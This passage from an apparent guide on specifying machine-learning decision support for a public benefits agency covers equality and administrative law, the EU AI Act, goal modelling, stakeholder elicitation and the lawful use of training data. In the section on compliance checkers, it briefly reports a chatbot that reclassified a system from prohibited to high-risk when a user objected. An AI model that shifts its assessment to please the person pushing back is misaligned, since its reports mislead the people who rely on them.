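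Although nobody proved that the software was biased, the police breached the equality duty because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether it was. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose its training data. The judges found this understandable, but the police still had to meet the duty themselves because they could not delegate it. Having an officer check each match before the police approached anyone did not satisfy the duty either, because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

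A police witness had presented figures on the sex and race of the people the software matched. But the police deleted everyone else's data almost immediately, so nobody knew how many women or Black people the cameras had scanned. The police could count false positives in each group but could not calculate a false positive rate. They had deleted the data to protect privacy, but this also removed the evidence they needed to check for discrimination. A benefits agency should look for conflicts like this before launch. It might keep anonymous totals for each group, or run a separate test with people who agree to take part.

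The equality duty concerns what an authority does to inform itself, so the agency can turn part of it into a requirement before a model exists. Under this requirement, nobody may use the model on real applications until the agency has error rates by sex and ethnic group from a test its own staff can inspect.

### Administrative law

Public bodies must also make decisions lawfully, whatever tools they use. The details vary between countries, but courts commonly ask whether officials considered the relevant factors, kept an open mind, and could explain the result.

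Officials must consider the factors that the statute makes relevant and ignore the rest. A machine learning model can use any input that improves its predictions, including irrelevant ones. If applications sent after midnight contained more errors in the past, a model might use the time of submission, even though it is irrelevant under the statute. The agency could require a named lawyer to approve a written explanation of how each input relates to the statute's purpose.

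The rule against fettering discretion forbids officials to apply a policy so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases. In the leading British case, the Board of Trade refused British Oxygen an investment grant for more than £4 million of gas cylinders because each cost about £20 and the Board did not pay grants on items costing less than £25. In 1970, the House of Lords held that the Board could have such a policy as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, the benefits agency can set a threshold for flags, but a caseworker needs the time and authority to leave a flagged application alone.

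In *Bridges*, South Wales Police lost partly because their rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. A specification therefore has to state who may use a system, on whom and for what purpose, without deciding the result of each case in advance.

Public bodies must give reasons for many administrative decisions, though not for all of them in every country. "The rent on your form differs from the rent in your lease" is a much better reason than "The model gave this application 0.83", because it tells the applicant what to correct. If the agency wants caseworkers to write reasons like this, the system must show them which entries to compare. Some kinds of model make that much easier than others, so the agency should tell developers about this requirement before they choose one.

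### Canada and the United States

Canada and the United States have rules specifically for government use of automation, and they treat decision support differently. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments answer a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels. Higher levels carry stricter duties, such as giving more detailed explanations, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision.

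In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. The benefits agency's model assists caseworkers, so it would fall under the Canadian directive. Whether it counted as high-impact under the American memorandum would depend largely on how heavily caseworkers relied on its output.

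### From a provision to a requirement

Once the agency has the list of laws, it can work through them one provision at a time. In *Addressing Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering* (2007), Otto and Antón reviewed some fifty years of attempts to use legal texts in system development. They found that statutes are hard to work with because they are ambiguous, refer to one another, define ordinary words in special ways, and often change.

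The engineer should therefore begin by recording which provision a requirement comes from and the date of the version used. This is the first step in *traceability*, a recorded link from each requirement back to its source and forward to its test. Three of the 40 risks listed by Schnitzer and colleagues come from Article 10(5), which set conditions for using sensitive data to detect bias. Two months after they finished their analysis, the amending regulation deleted that paragraph and moved its substance to a new Article 4a. An agency that had recorded these links would find every affected requirement in minutes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks such changes in a copy of the Act, with additions in green and deletions in red.

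Next, the engineer identifies who owes the duty, which can be difficult because a provision may not name them. Article 9 states that a risk management system "shall be established, implemented, documented and maintained" but does not name who must do this. Article 16 makes providers responsible for their systems' compliance. If nobody checks Article 16, the agency and its supplier may each assume that the other will do the work.

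The engineer then marks whether the provision obliges, permits or makes an exception. Breaux and Antón did this for the whole US privacy rule on health records in *Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements* (2008). They extracted who may or must do what with which data, and set priorities among the rules so that systems would not disclose information unlawfully. Confusing "may" with "must" can change the law's effect. For example, if a statute says that officials may check any application, a specification that sends every flagged application to an investigator turns a power into an obligation, and may also fetter the caseworkers' discretion.

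Some methods leave out permissions. Schnitzer and colleagues first split the articles into 111 candidate statements, using the Act's structure and each new "shall", "must" or "may" to separate them. They then removed 24, including seven permissions, which left 87. Leaving out permissions works for counting obligations, but an agency that did the same would record the safeguards for using sensitive data and lose the sentence that allows it to use that data.

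The next step is to follow cross-references, since an exception may be several articles away or in another law. Siena and colleagues designed a modelling language, Nòmos, that helps with this. *Designing Law-Compliant Software Requirements* (2009) uses it to represent a law as a set of relations between parties, in which one party's duty is another party's claim, and one rule can take priority over another. Asking who holds the claim often reveals someone the engineers had forgotten. The model then connects each duty to the goals of the people or systems responsible for it. The result shows that the law would be obeyed under the domain assumption that everyone does their part.

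Boella and colleagues criticised this whole line of research in *A Critical Analysis of Legal Requirements Engineering from the Perspective of Legal Practice* (2014). They argued that engineers rarely develop their methods with legal practitioners and so rely on a simplified view of law. A lawyer reads a provision in light of its purpose, earlier judgments and competing interpretations. An engineer who extracts a single requirement from it has chosen one of these interpretations, perhaps without noticing.

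People with legal training can disagree widely about whether an AI system complies with the AI Act. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), six of them assessed technical documents for fictional AI systems. Each of the 120 documents went to three readers, who rated its compliance with one article of the Act from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). One credit-scoring system's risk management received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Overall agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Part of the disagreement came from one particularly strict reader and one particularly lenient one.

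The engineers' methods are still useful, but the agency has to record ambiguity instead of quietly resolving it. Otherwise, the first developer to implement an unclear rule usually decides what it means. For each unclear word, the lawyers should write down the plausible readings, the one they chose and why, who approved it, and what would make them reconsider, such as a court judgment or a new standard. The agency then has a documented position that it can defend or correct.

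### One sentence taken apart

The first sentence of Article 26(11) applies directly to the benefits agency. It covers deployers of Annex III systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions related to natural persons". These deployers "shall inform the natural persons that they are subject to the use" of the system. The July 2026 amendments did not change that wording.

An international standard for requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, divides a requirement into parts, and Schnitzer and colleagues applied that division to the Act. In this sentence, the condition is that the system is listed and helps to make decisions about people. The subject is the deployer, so the duty stays with the agency even if a supplier's software prints the letters. The verb "shall" creates an obligation, and the action is to inform. A requirement normally also includes a constraint, such as a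 deadline or a form, but this one has none.

The sentence leaves the separate transparency duties in Article 50 intact, and the next sentence places law enforcement uses under a different EU directive. The benefits agency corrects payments, so its lawyers would probably decide that the law enforcement exception does not apply. They would have to reconsider if the agency began passing flags to prosecutors.

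Because the constraint is missing, the agency could inform people before or after it scores their applications, by letter or on its website, and it could inform everyone or only those the model flags. The sentence covers people who are subject to the use of the system, and the model scores all 10,000 applications, so telling only the 1,000 flagged applicants would be hard to defend. When and how to inform people has no obvious answer. Suppose the agency's lawyers choose a cautious reading and the engineers write four requirements. Each has a *fit criterion*, the test and threshold used to decide whether the agency has met it.

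| Requirement | Fit criterion | What the agency had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Every applicant receives an individual notice before the model scores the application. | In each month's logs, every score has a later time than the notice for that application. | When to inform people, and that a notice on the website is not enough |
| A partner whose data the model uses receives a notice too. | In a random sample of 200 joint applications, all 200 files contain one. | Who is "subject to the use" of the system |
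| Readers understand that an AI system helps to choose which applications go to an investigator. | After one reading, at least 18 of 20 recent applicants can explain this in their own words. | Whether "inform" requires understanding, and how much |
| People who cannot use the standard notice get the same information in another form. | Testers who apply by telephone and in large print each receive a usable notice before scoring. | Which forms to offer |

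A tester could check all four criteria without legal training, and the agency could write them before anyone trains a model. But they require less than the sentence in the Act they came from. Under the Act, the agency owes this duty to each person, yet a notice could meet the third criterion even if one reader in ten misunderstood it, which could mean 1,000 applicants a year. Even if a sample of 200 files has no missing notices, notices could still be missing from up to about 1.5% of joint applications. Meeting the first criterion proves that the agency sent a notice, but not that it arrived.

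The four requirements also separate the duty from its purpose. People need to know about a system partly so that they can correct their data, ask for an explanation or object, yet a notice with no telephone number could pass all four tests. Engineers might add a fifth requirement to fix that, but they cannot list everything that a court might expect from the word "inform". If the agency runs the model on old applications that it has already paid, the Act's sentence already covers those people, but the first requirement covers them only if somebody remembers to count them as applicants.

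For this reason, the agency should keep the original sentence next to the four requirements and follow the original sentence if they conflict. The individual notice is an *operationalisation*, a concrete measure chosen to carry out an abstract duty. If the notice does not work, the agency can replace it but is still bound by the duty.

### How organisations and software cope with this work

Few organisations seem to have a routine for this that a public body could copy. For *From Obligation to Specification*, a study led by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners. Fourteen of the 15 considered the AI Act important for their work, but only one reported requirements that their organisation had fully implemented and was monitoring. Six relied on checklists, tables or wikis, and none had automated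 evidence collection. Seven spent less than ten hours a month on regulatory obligations. Respondents complained that their daily work left them too little time for the Act and that they were unsure how to interpret it.

These numbers are only indicative. Lai and colleagues recruited through their own networks and social media, so people already interested in the Act were more likely to answer. None of the 15 respondents gave public administration as their sector. Those working on high-risk systems appeared less prepared than the others, scoring 40 points against 60 on an index of readiness, but there were only about five of them.

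Users of free online compliance checkers typically answer questions about a system and receive a report on its risk level and the duties that follow. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these checkers in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Ten covered the EU AI Act's bans and its classification of high-risk systems. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, and only five covered the deployer's duties in Article 26, which the European Commission's own checker omitted.

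The checkers were also unreliable at the basic steps of reading a provision. Tao and colleagues described six invented systems to the eight checkers that used questionnaires and collected 48 reports. Only four of the eight established whether the user was a provider, a deployer or something else, so users of the others could receive a list of another party's duties. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is justified because the law depends on facts that a checker lacks, but the reports often did not identify the missing fact or explain how it would change the answer.

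Most sentences containing words like "must" or "should" restated a duty without explaining how to meet it. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent, and a user who disliked the result could describe the system differently to get another. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. It also answered the same question differently depending on which language model it ran on, and the newer model's answer was right.

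An agency could use a checker as a starting point, but should not treat its report as evidence of compliance. Tao and colleagues chose the 12 tools in September 2025, and some have probably improved since. Their only high-risk example was a company offering software to screen job applicants, so the study is weak evidence of how the tools would handle a public body that uses a model on its own applicants.

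Language models do better when they receive the relevant article and a document to judge. Marino and colleagues gave ten models 120 documents that their legal experts had rated. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven documents. The weakest, o3 mini, rated compliance higher than the experts did on 54% of the documents and lower on fewer than 2%. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but also less accurate overall.

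Stronger models have since replaced all ten, so these scores are a poor guide to the best tools available now. The test's design is a more lasting limitation. A language model wrote the documents, each covered a single article, and none described a benefits system. The models judged finished descriptions, so they did not have to discover which laws applied, find the duty-holder in another article or notice that a term was ambiguous. Because the experts disagreed so much among themselves, a model that matches their median may still disagree with the lawyer who has to defend the agency in court.

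The practitioners in the Fraunhofer study wanted help from such tools, but on conditions. Most would accept an error rate of no more than 10%, and eight of the 15 preferred an assistant whose work a person must approve. Nine considered accurate references to sources essential for trust. With a reference, a lawyer can quickly check whether Article 26 contains the duty that a model attributes to it. The agency can also test a tool on provisions that its staff have already analysed by hand, such as Article 26(11), and check whether the output flags the question of who counts as "subject to the use" of the system or assumes an answer without saying so.

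## Finding out what staff, managers and affected people need

The agency may have a full list of its legal duties and still not know how long a caseworker spends on each application or which question on the form applicants misread. Requirements engineers call finding this out *elicitation*. They interview people, watch them at work, run workshops and show them sketches of the system. Asking people for a list of requirements seldom works, because they leave out whatever they take for granted and describe what they want at different levels of detail. For example, a manager may ask for fewer wrong payments, while a caseworker asks for a button that opens the lease next to the form.

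### Goals, agents and assumptions

Engineers can put such wishes in order with a *goal model*. In KAOS, a goal-modelling method from the 1990s, a *goal* is a condition that people want to hold, and an *agent* is any person, program or device that can help to bring it about. Engineers break a broad goal into smaller ones by asking how to achieve it. As *The SysML/KAOS Domain Modeling Approach* (2017) explains, they can do this in two ways. In an AND refinement, the parent goal requires every subgoal. In an OR refinement, any one subgoal is enough, so the branches are alternatives. Part of the benefits agency's model might look like this:

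- Every applicant receives the correct payment. (AND)
  - Officials correct the errors they find.
  - Officials find the material errors. (OR)
    - Caseworkers read every application in full.
    - The online form rejects contradictory answers.
    - A model flags likely errors and a caseworker checks each flag.

Seeing the alternatives side by side makes managers less likely to forget that a better form might solve the problem without a model. If they choose the model, the engineers set one goal for the software and another for the caseworker. The software must flag applications whose stated rent differs from the lease, and a caseworker must compare the two documents before referring anyone. Both goals depend on the lease on file showing the current rent.

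Engineers stop dividing a goal once a single agent can take responsibility for it. If that agent is software, KAOS treats this *leaf goal* as a software requirement, and it goes in the specification. If the agent is a person, such as a caseworker who has to compare two documents, the goal becomes an assumption, because programming can't ensure that the person does it. Managers then have to make the assumption true by giving caseworkers enough time and checking that they do the comparison.

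KAOS also includes *soft goals*, which are qualities to improve as far as possible, and *obstacles*, which are conditions that could prevent a goal. In the braking system that Bennaceur and colleagues studied, smooth braking is a soft goal, and having to brake in an emergency is an obstacle to it. For the agency, an obstacle would be a lease photo that is too blurred for software to read.

### A police project, from interviews to models

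Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, give an unusually detailed account of this work. Since late 2020, they have been designing a decision-support system with a British law enforcement agency to help investigators of online sexual offences against children decide which suspects to look at first. The investigators need this help because they have far more text than they can read.

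Psychologists on the team interviewed 11 investigators about their current work and what they would want from a tool. Security rules allowed only summary notes, and the team made some of them vaguer to protect sensitive details. When researchers later disagreed about what an investigator had meant, they could not look up the exact words and had to ask again.

Senior managers rated an initial set of goals red, amber or green by importance. Two researchers, a psychologist and a software engineer, then separately derived further goals from the interview notes. They matched on 429 goals and had to discuss 474. Their agreement score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.42 and 0.52 for the first three interviews, while they were still settling terminology, and at least 0.62 for the rest. A public body that has only one analyst read the notes would miss such disagreements.

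After removing duplicates, the team had 557 unique goals, of which 58 concerned qualities and 499 concerned things that should happen. The team classified 203 of the 499 as environment assumptions, discussed the other 296, and judged 30 to be software requirements within the scope of a prototype. Although the system was meant to use machine learning, the team assigned only half of these 30 requirements to learned models. It assigned 13 to ordinary software and two to investigators, though KAOS's own rule would class those two as assumptions rather than requirements.

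Some assumptions involved new work for investigators. For example, several investigators said they would be happy to give feedback to improve the tool's predictions. An agency that relies on such an offer should work out how many hours a week the feedback will take and whose other work it will delay.

Investigators also spoke of "high harm" and "life-threatening" cases, but the meaning of these terms varied between investigators and contexts. The team could not write a test for them from the interviews alone, so it examined how such ideas appeared in the case files. Psychologists and linguists had been marking passages in 339 cases with codes, which are labels with written definitions. The team matched the concepts in its goals to these codes, sometimes combining several codes for one concept. This makes a vague term testable, but it can change the term's meaning, since "high harm" may come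 to mean whatever harm the coders could find in a chat log. Someone responsible for the policy should approve the resulting definition.

The matching also showed that much of the labelling was unnecessary for these goals. The team used 106 of the 636 codes for behaviour and 59 of the 173 codes for language. Alrajeh and colleagues later concentrated on labels that served a goal, although they found broad labelling useful at the start for learning what the files contained.

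When a goal had no matching label, the team tried to add one, asked for more data or changed the goal. If none of this worked, a model could not learn the task, so the team gave it to a person or dropped it. The team also did not use models for goals that depended on facts not visible in the text or that needed very high precision, such as legal thresholds. A goal could fail if it was so narrow that few passages matched it, or so broad that the matching passages had little in common.

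For the goals it did give to models, the team wrote fit criteria as minimum scores. Its example is a precision of at least 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.85. It tried two kinds of model: BERT, a language model that the team trained further on its own labels, and a program that learns logical rules from examples. Alrajeh and colleagues report results for three features of the text:

| Labelled examples | BERT: precision | BERT: recall | Rule learner: precision | Rule learner: recall |
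|---|---|---|---|---|
| 957 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 664 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 72 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

If the example thresholds applied to all three features, BERT would pass only on the first and the rule learner only on the last. Neither would pass on the second, despite its 664 examples. Nobody could have worked this out from the interviews. The perfect recall in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test probably contained few cases. If there were 20, a model that finds 86% of cases on average would find all of them in about 5% of such tests.

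The team treated each assignment of a task to a model as provisional. When a model scored too low, the team relabelled the data, gave the task to another agent or revised the goal. Alrajeh and colleagues conclude that KAOS has no place for data and propose linking each leaf goal to the datasets and labels it needs. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) similarly extends goal models to help engineers compare candidate datasets.

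The project is good evidence of the problems that elicitation can uncover, but weaker evidence for KAOS, because nobody tried another method on the same task. The goals also came from investigators and their managers, so people the system might wrongly list as suspects had no part in setting them. The team made fairness a soft goal and relied on investigators to notice and report biased predictions, which in KAOS terms is an assumption that busy people will do so. The judges in *Bridges* had refused to accept human checking as a substitute for finding out whether software was biased.

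### What practitioners already knew

Public bodies had met many of these difficulties earlier. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) reports interviews from late 2016 with 27 people who built, bought or managed machine learning systems for governments in five wealthy countries outside the United States. They worked in areas such as tax, policing and child protection.

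Many of their requirements concerned what colleagues would accept. Two tax agencies had the skills to build neural networks but often chose simpler models because managers and users wanted to understand the logic. A contractor who predicted knife crime for a police force agreed on a target of around 75% accuracy before modelling began. The contractor then cut the model from 18,000 variables to eight, which made it easier to understand but gave up accuracy above the target.

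Explaining performance to managers was harder. One police modeller predicted road collisions from 40 million records, very few of which involved a crash. The model looked almost 100% accurate to senior managers, but its precision was only 20%. Managers understood this when it was expressed as a one-in-five chance of an accident at a given place tomorrow. In another force, officers were disappointed that automatic crime maps resembled the maps analysts used to draw, although the modeller had aimed to save the analysts several days of work. The agency should ask its managers early on whether they want the model to find errors that caseworkers miss or to find the same errors faster.

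Practitioners also set ethical limits that the law did not require. One tax modeller kept an informal list of variables to avoid, including age and location, both of which the law allowed. A modeller in a justice ministry left out race even though an outside academic had asked why such a predictive variable was missing. Rules like these can be lost when the people who keep them leave. One manager described their modeller as "the single point of failure for the entire force".

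The interviews also show why the agency should talk to more than one group of staff. Police motorcyclists were happy for a model to direct them to one high-risk place after another, while helicopter pilots resented losing the choice of where to fly. People who collect data may also know things that modellers don't. One force investigated human trafficking at car washes after a tip-off. Because it had few other reports of trafficking, its model then predicted trafficking only at car washes.

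Veale and colleagues warned researchers against assuming that such practitioners are naive about fairness. They recruited interviewees partly through recommendations, which may have favoured people who cared about the subject. Later studies suggest that awareness is often not enough. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) interviewed 26 software practitioners in several countries and found that deadlines, missing features and the model's effectiveness often took priority over fairness.

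Later studies also examine more closely who makes the decisions. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) describes how data professionals end up deciding matters central to a public body's mandate. Leon, Eslami and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities and found that decades-old purchasing rules shape which AI a city buys and who controls it. The agency should therefore turn a modeller's private list into written requirements that a senior official approves and a supplier must follow.

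### Ethical constraints where the law is silent

Relying on a modeller's conscience also gives a narrow set of ethical requirements. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an international engineers' association, offers a more systematic way to find them. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes how an organisation follows the standard with help from a *Value Lead*, who knows enough ethics and engineering to guide the discussion but does not make the decisions alone.

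The project team and representatives of the people concerned begin with three questions, each of which comes from a tradition in moral philosophy:

- Which human, social or economic values would the system help or harm if it were in wide use?
- How would it affect people's character in the long run?
- Which principles does the team consider so important that it wants society to keep them?

Suppose a former applicant tells the benefits agency that the question about household income is confusing and that the investigation felt like an accusation. The team might record fairness as the core value and define it here as "nobody faces an investigation because our form misled them". It then checks the law and the philosophical literature for aspects of fairness that nobody mentioned.

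Next, senior managers and representatives rank the values. The criteria include whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. They can't rank a legal duty so low that the system would break the law.

The team then writes an *Ethical Value Requirement*, which may apply to the software or to the organisation. The agency might require caseworkers to telephone applicants before considering a referral if their only inconsistency is in the household income question. The fit criterion could be that all 50 files in a monthly sample contain a note of the call. The team also asks what could prevent the calls. If caseworkers are likely to skip them when they are busy, the software could block the referral until someone has logged a call, and managers could set aside time for calls. A *Value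 Register* links the value to the requirement and to these controls.

The Value Lead should also keep people from starting with a ready-made list of principles. Spiekermann and Winkler report that students who had read such a list chose privacy as the main issue in a location-tracking system for older shoppers. Another group, which had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, chose helpfulness. Because the groups differed in both respects, the visit may have mattered more than the list. Whichever mattered more, the agency would do well to have its team visit the waiting room and talk to the people there.

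The evidence for the method comes mostly from its developers, and Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. Students who applied it to a telemedicine start-up listed 54 possible harms and 63 benefits, but a longer list doesn't prove that the finished system will be better. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, acknowledge that it is difficult to measure how ethical a system is. In a telemedicine case study, managers were less willing to change their plans because they had already fixed the business purpose. The agency would have the same difficulty if it applied the method after a minister had announced the model.

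Smaller projects can use lighter methods. SE-ML's *Specify Responsible AI Requirements Before Development Begins* recommends ethical user stories, such as "As an applicant who reads the form in a second language, I expect a caseworker to ask me about an unclear answer." It also recommends *personas*, which are invented people who represent groups that a system may fail. But the agency's own staff would write the personas, so these could only reflect what the staff already knew. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), practitioners in two organisations judged whether possible sources of unfairness were realistic in their own work. The exercise uncovered concerns they had paid little attention to and existing safeguards they had not thought of as fairness measures.

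### Who speaks for affected people

Agencies often ask professionals to speak for the people a system affects. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents about three American systems. One was a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016 to score families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings. According to its process evaluation, the outside participants included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents listed affected families as participants.

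Such professionals know a lot, but their interests can differ from the families'. People at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data. Researchers had heard affected families object that the tool treated poverty as a sign of danger to children, but the documents did not record this objection. Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies decide in advance which kinds of comment they will record, and so filter out refusals and challenges to the system's purpose. They studied only documents, so they can show that the objection is missing from the record but not that no official ever heard it.

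Researchers have used many methods to involve people more directly, including the workshops, role play and combined votes listed in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024) describes sessions in which homeless people, service providers and county workers used comic strips to discuss an AI system. People without technical training were able to contribute to how the developers framed the problem and which data they chose. The agency could use the same method to ask former applicants what they would do if they received a referral letter. Having a language model conduct the interviews would be cheaper, but *REConnect* (2025) warns that this could systematically filter out a community's values.

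The agency should recruit people whom it investigated and found to have done nothing wrong, as well as people whose errors cost them money. It should pay them for their time, meet some of them without caseworkers present, and let them correct its notes. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) found in *Studying Up Public Sector AI* that officials wanted more practical support for this, because they saw large differences in knowledge and power between themselves and the people they needed to involve.

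### When affected people reject the system

Some of these people will say that the agency should not build the model at all. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, raised this possibility openly in seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents who had been through the American child welfare system and people who worked in it. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Some participants came through a parents' organisation and few had been in foster care, so the numbers do not represent everyone affected.

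Their reasons are more useful to an engineer than the count. Some participants objected to particular data, such as postcodes, and the agency could turn that into a constraint. Others opposed using models to decide whom to investigate but would have accepted them for directing money or childcare to families, which needs a different target variable. Some wanted the data used to assess the welfare agency instead of the parents. Others preferred better working conditions for staff or direct payments to families, which belong in the goal model as OR branches that involve no software. A few wanted to abolish the child welfare system, which no requirement on a model could satisfy.

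If someone objects to the system being built at all, the agency should attach the objection to the top goal in the speaker's own words. If it records "they should not do this to us" as a soft goal called "trust", the engineers will try to address it by improving the leaflet that explains the system. The objection also reopens the question of whether to build the system. Engineers cannot answer that, so a senior official should reply in writing before the agency pays a supplier.

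In Detroit, opponents of police facial recognition spoke at council hearings for years, but the council still extended the contract in 2020. A later ordinance required a hearing and a vote before the police adopted new surveillance technology, but it exempted urgent circumstances, which the police could define themselves. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, opposed a welfare model that the city went on to test.

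Pandey and Saxena found a partial exception in Oakland, California, which they attribute to four conditions. The power to refuse was in law before consultation began, the commission that reviewed proposals was independent of the police, the city had to show that benefits outweighed costs, and reviews continued every year. Residents still had no veto, because the elected council decided after considering the commission's advice. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents from it.

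Elected politicians should arguably make the final decision, because some of the people affected, such as children in child welfare cases, cannot attend a workshop. But politicians can weigh an objection only if it reaches them unaltered. Before inviting anyone, the agency should publish who can stop the project and on what grounds. If nobody can, it should say so in the invitation and ask only about the design.

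### Turning organisational limits into requirements

Staff are less likely to mention limits they live with every day, such as old computers and slow security checks. Engineers should ask about them directly, because they may otherwise discover them after building the model. As Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, a Brazilian team developed a text classifier on graphics processors, but the production computers had none. The benefits agency might record its own limits like this:

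| Limit | Requirement | Fit criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance: the supplier's developers may not see applicants' names | Developers receive only files from which the agency has removed names and addresses. | A cleared employee checks 200 files before each delivery and finds neither. |
| Staff time: investigators can handle 1,000 cases a year | The number of flags stays within what investigators can handle. | On last year's applications, the system flags no more than 1,000. |
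| Hardware: the agency has only ordinary servers | The model runs on those servers. | It scores 40 applications, about one working day's intake, in under an hour. |
| Budget: the agency can afford only one data scientist | Another employee can keep the system running. | Once a year, that employee restarts and retrains it from written instructions without help. |
| Policy: managers do not want to select people by neighbourhood | The model does not use location. | The list of inputs contains no address, postcode or area code. |

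An employee has to meet the fourth requirement, so in KAOS it is an assumption. It will hold only if managers give that employee time to practise.

For each limit, the agency should also record who could lift it, how long that would take and how much it would cost. A manager can buy a server within weeks, while security clearance may take months and depend on another department. Without that record, engineers may design around a limit that a small payment would have removed.

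Some of these limits also affect applicants. To give investigators a steady workload, a manager might prefer exactly 20 flags a week to 1,000 a year. An application would then be more likely to be investigated if it arrived in a quiet week, when there were fewer suspicious applications to fill the 20 places. A fixed threshold would treat applications the same every week but make the workload uneven. Someone accountable for how the agency treats applicants therefore needs to approve the choice between a weekly quota and a fixed threshold.

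## Specifying which data may be used and what they must contain

Before training, the agency cannot know how well a model will find errors, but it can decide which records developers may use, how old those records may be, who may see them and when to delete them. These requirements concern records that already exist and powers the law already grants, so a tester can check them without a model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) includes sources, access rights, freshness, retention and quality thresholds in such requirements, and treats each as a testable obligation on the pipeline, the chain of programs that prepares data for a model.

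Developers discover other data requirements only by experimenting, such as how many examples a model needs or which labels are too vague. In the Brazilian text classification project, Ferreira and colleagues reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria and found that the team had formally recorded only 40% of them. Most had emerged from experiments, model outputs and integration after modelling began. The agency can therefore decide early which data developers may use and what the records must contain, but it cannot yet determine whether those records will be enough.

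### The circular problem of data and purpose

A public body must have a justified purpose before it can obtain personal data, but it needs the data to find out whether that purpose is achievable. For example, an agency cannot show that a model would outperform its caseworkers until developers have trained one on old applications. Its data protection lawyer may refuse to release them until somebody shows that the model justifies the intrusion into applicants' privacy.

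The Norwegian labour and welfare agency, NAV (2022), must hold a meeting with each person on sick leave by week 26 unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary, and it must decide by week 17 whether to hold one. It wanted a model to predict how long each absence would last, and it examined with Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, whether the law allowed this.

The law gave NAV a clearer basis for using the model than for developing it. NAV could process a person's data to decide whether that person needed a meeting, so it could probably use a prediction as decision support. To develop the model, NAV needed the records of many people who were no longer on sick leave, including diagnoses and free text from their sick notes. Datatilsynet doubted that the same law covered this, and by then the tool was almost ready. NAV could not lawfully use a model that it had no right to develop.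 The benefits agency should ask its lawyers about training and use separately, before it pays for either.

Parliament can solve the problem by changing the law. In May 2026, a Norwegian parliamentary committee recommended a new clause for the state housing bank, which pays housing benefit. The clause, set out in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kommunal- og forvaltningskomiteen om Endringar i bustøttelova*, would let the bank use personal data to test, run and develop its IT systems, but only if doing so with anonymous or fictitious data would be impossible or disproportionately difficult. The clause does not mention machine learning, so lawyers could still argue about whether it covers training a model on past claimants' data.

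Without a new law, the agency has four ways to learn more while using little personal data:

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data: invented applications | The software reads every form, rejects forbidden fields and keeps its logs. | Whether real applications contain signs of error |
| Small approved feasibility study | Labels exist, few fields are blank, and a simple model comes close to the caseworkers. | How a model would treat small groups or next year's applicants |
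| Regulatory sandbox: a supervised trial with a regulator | How the regulator interprets the law for this project | Whether a court would agree |
| Staged approval: separate permission for each step | Each step used no more data than it needed. | Whether the next step will be lawful or succeed |

Invented applications contain only the patterns people put into them, so any errors a model finds in them reflect its designers' assumptions. Developers can make the applications more realistic by imitating real records, but they first need permission to process those records.

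A feasibility study might use 500 closed investigations, with names removed, and run for eight weeks on the agency's own servers. Managers should decide beforehand which result would end the project. The study also needs a legal basis. Datatilsynet held that more intrusive processing needs a clearer basis in law, which is a reason to keep the study small.

Amendments by the European Parliament and Council require every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The provider and the authority agree on a specific plan, and data protection authorities take part if the project involves personal data. Article 59 of the AI Act also allows participants, under strict conditions, to reuse data collected for other purposes to develop certain systems in the public interest, including those for public services. A sandbox does not necessarily end in approval. Datatilsynet's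 *NAV*, an English summary of the Norwegian project, describes the conclusions as neither binding decisions nor prior approval.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

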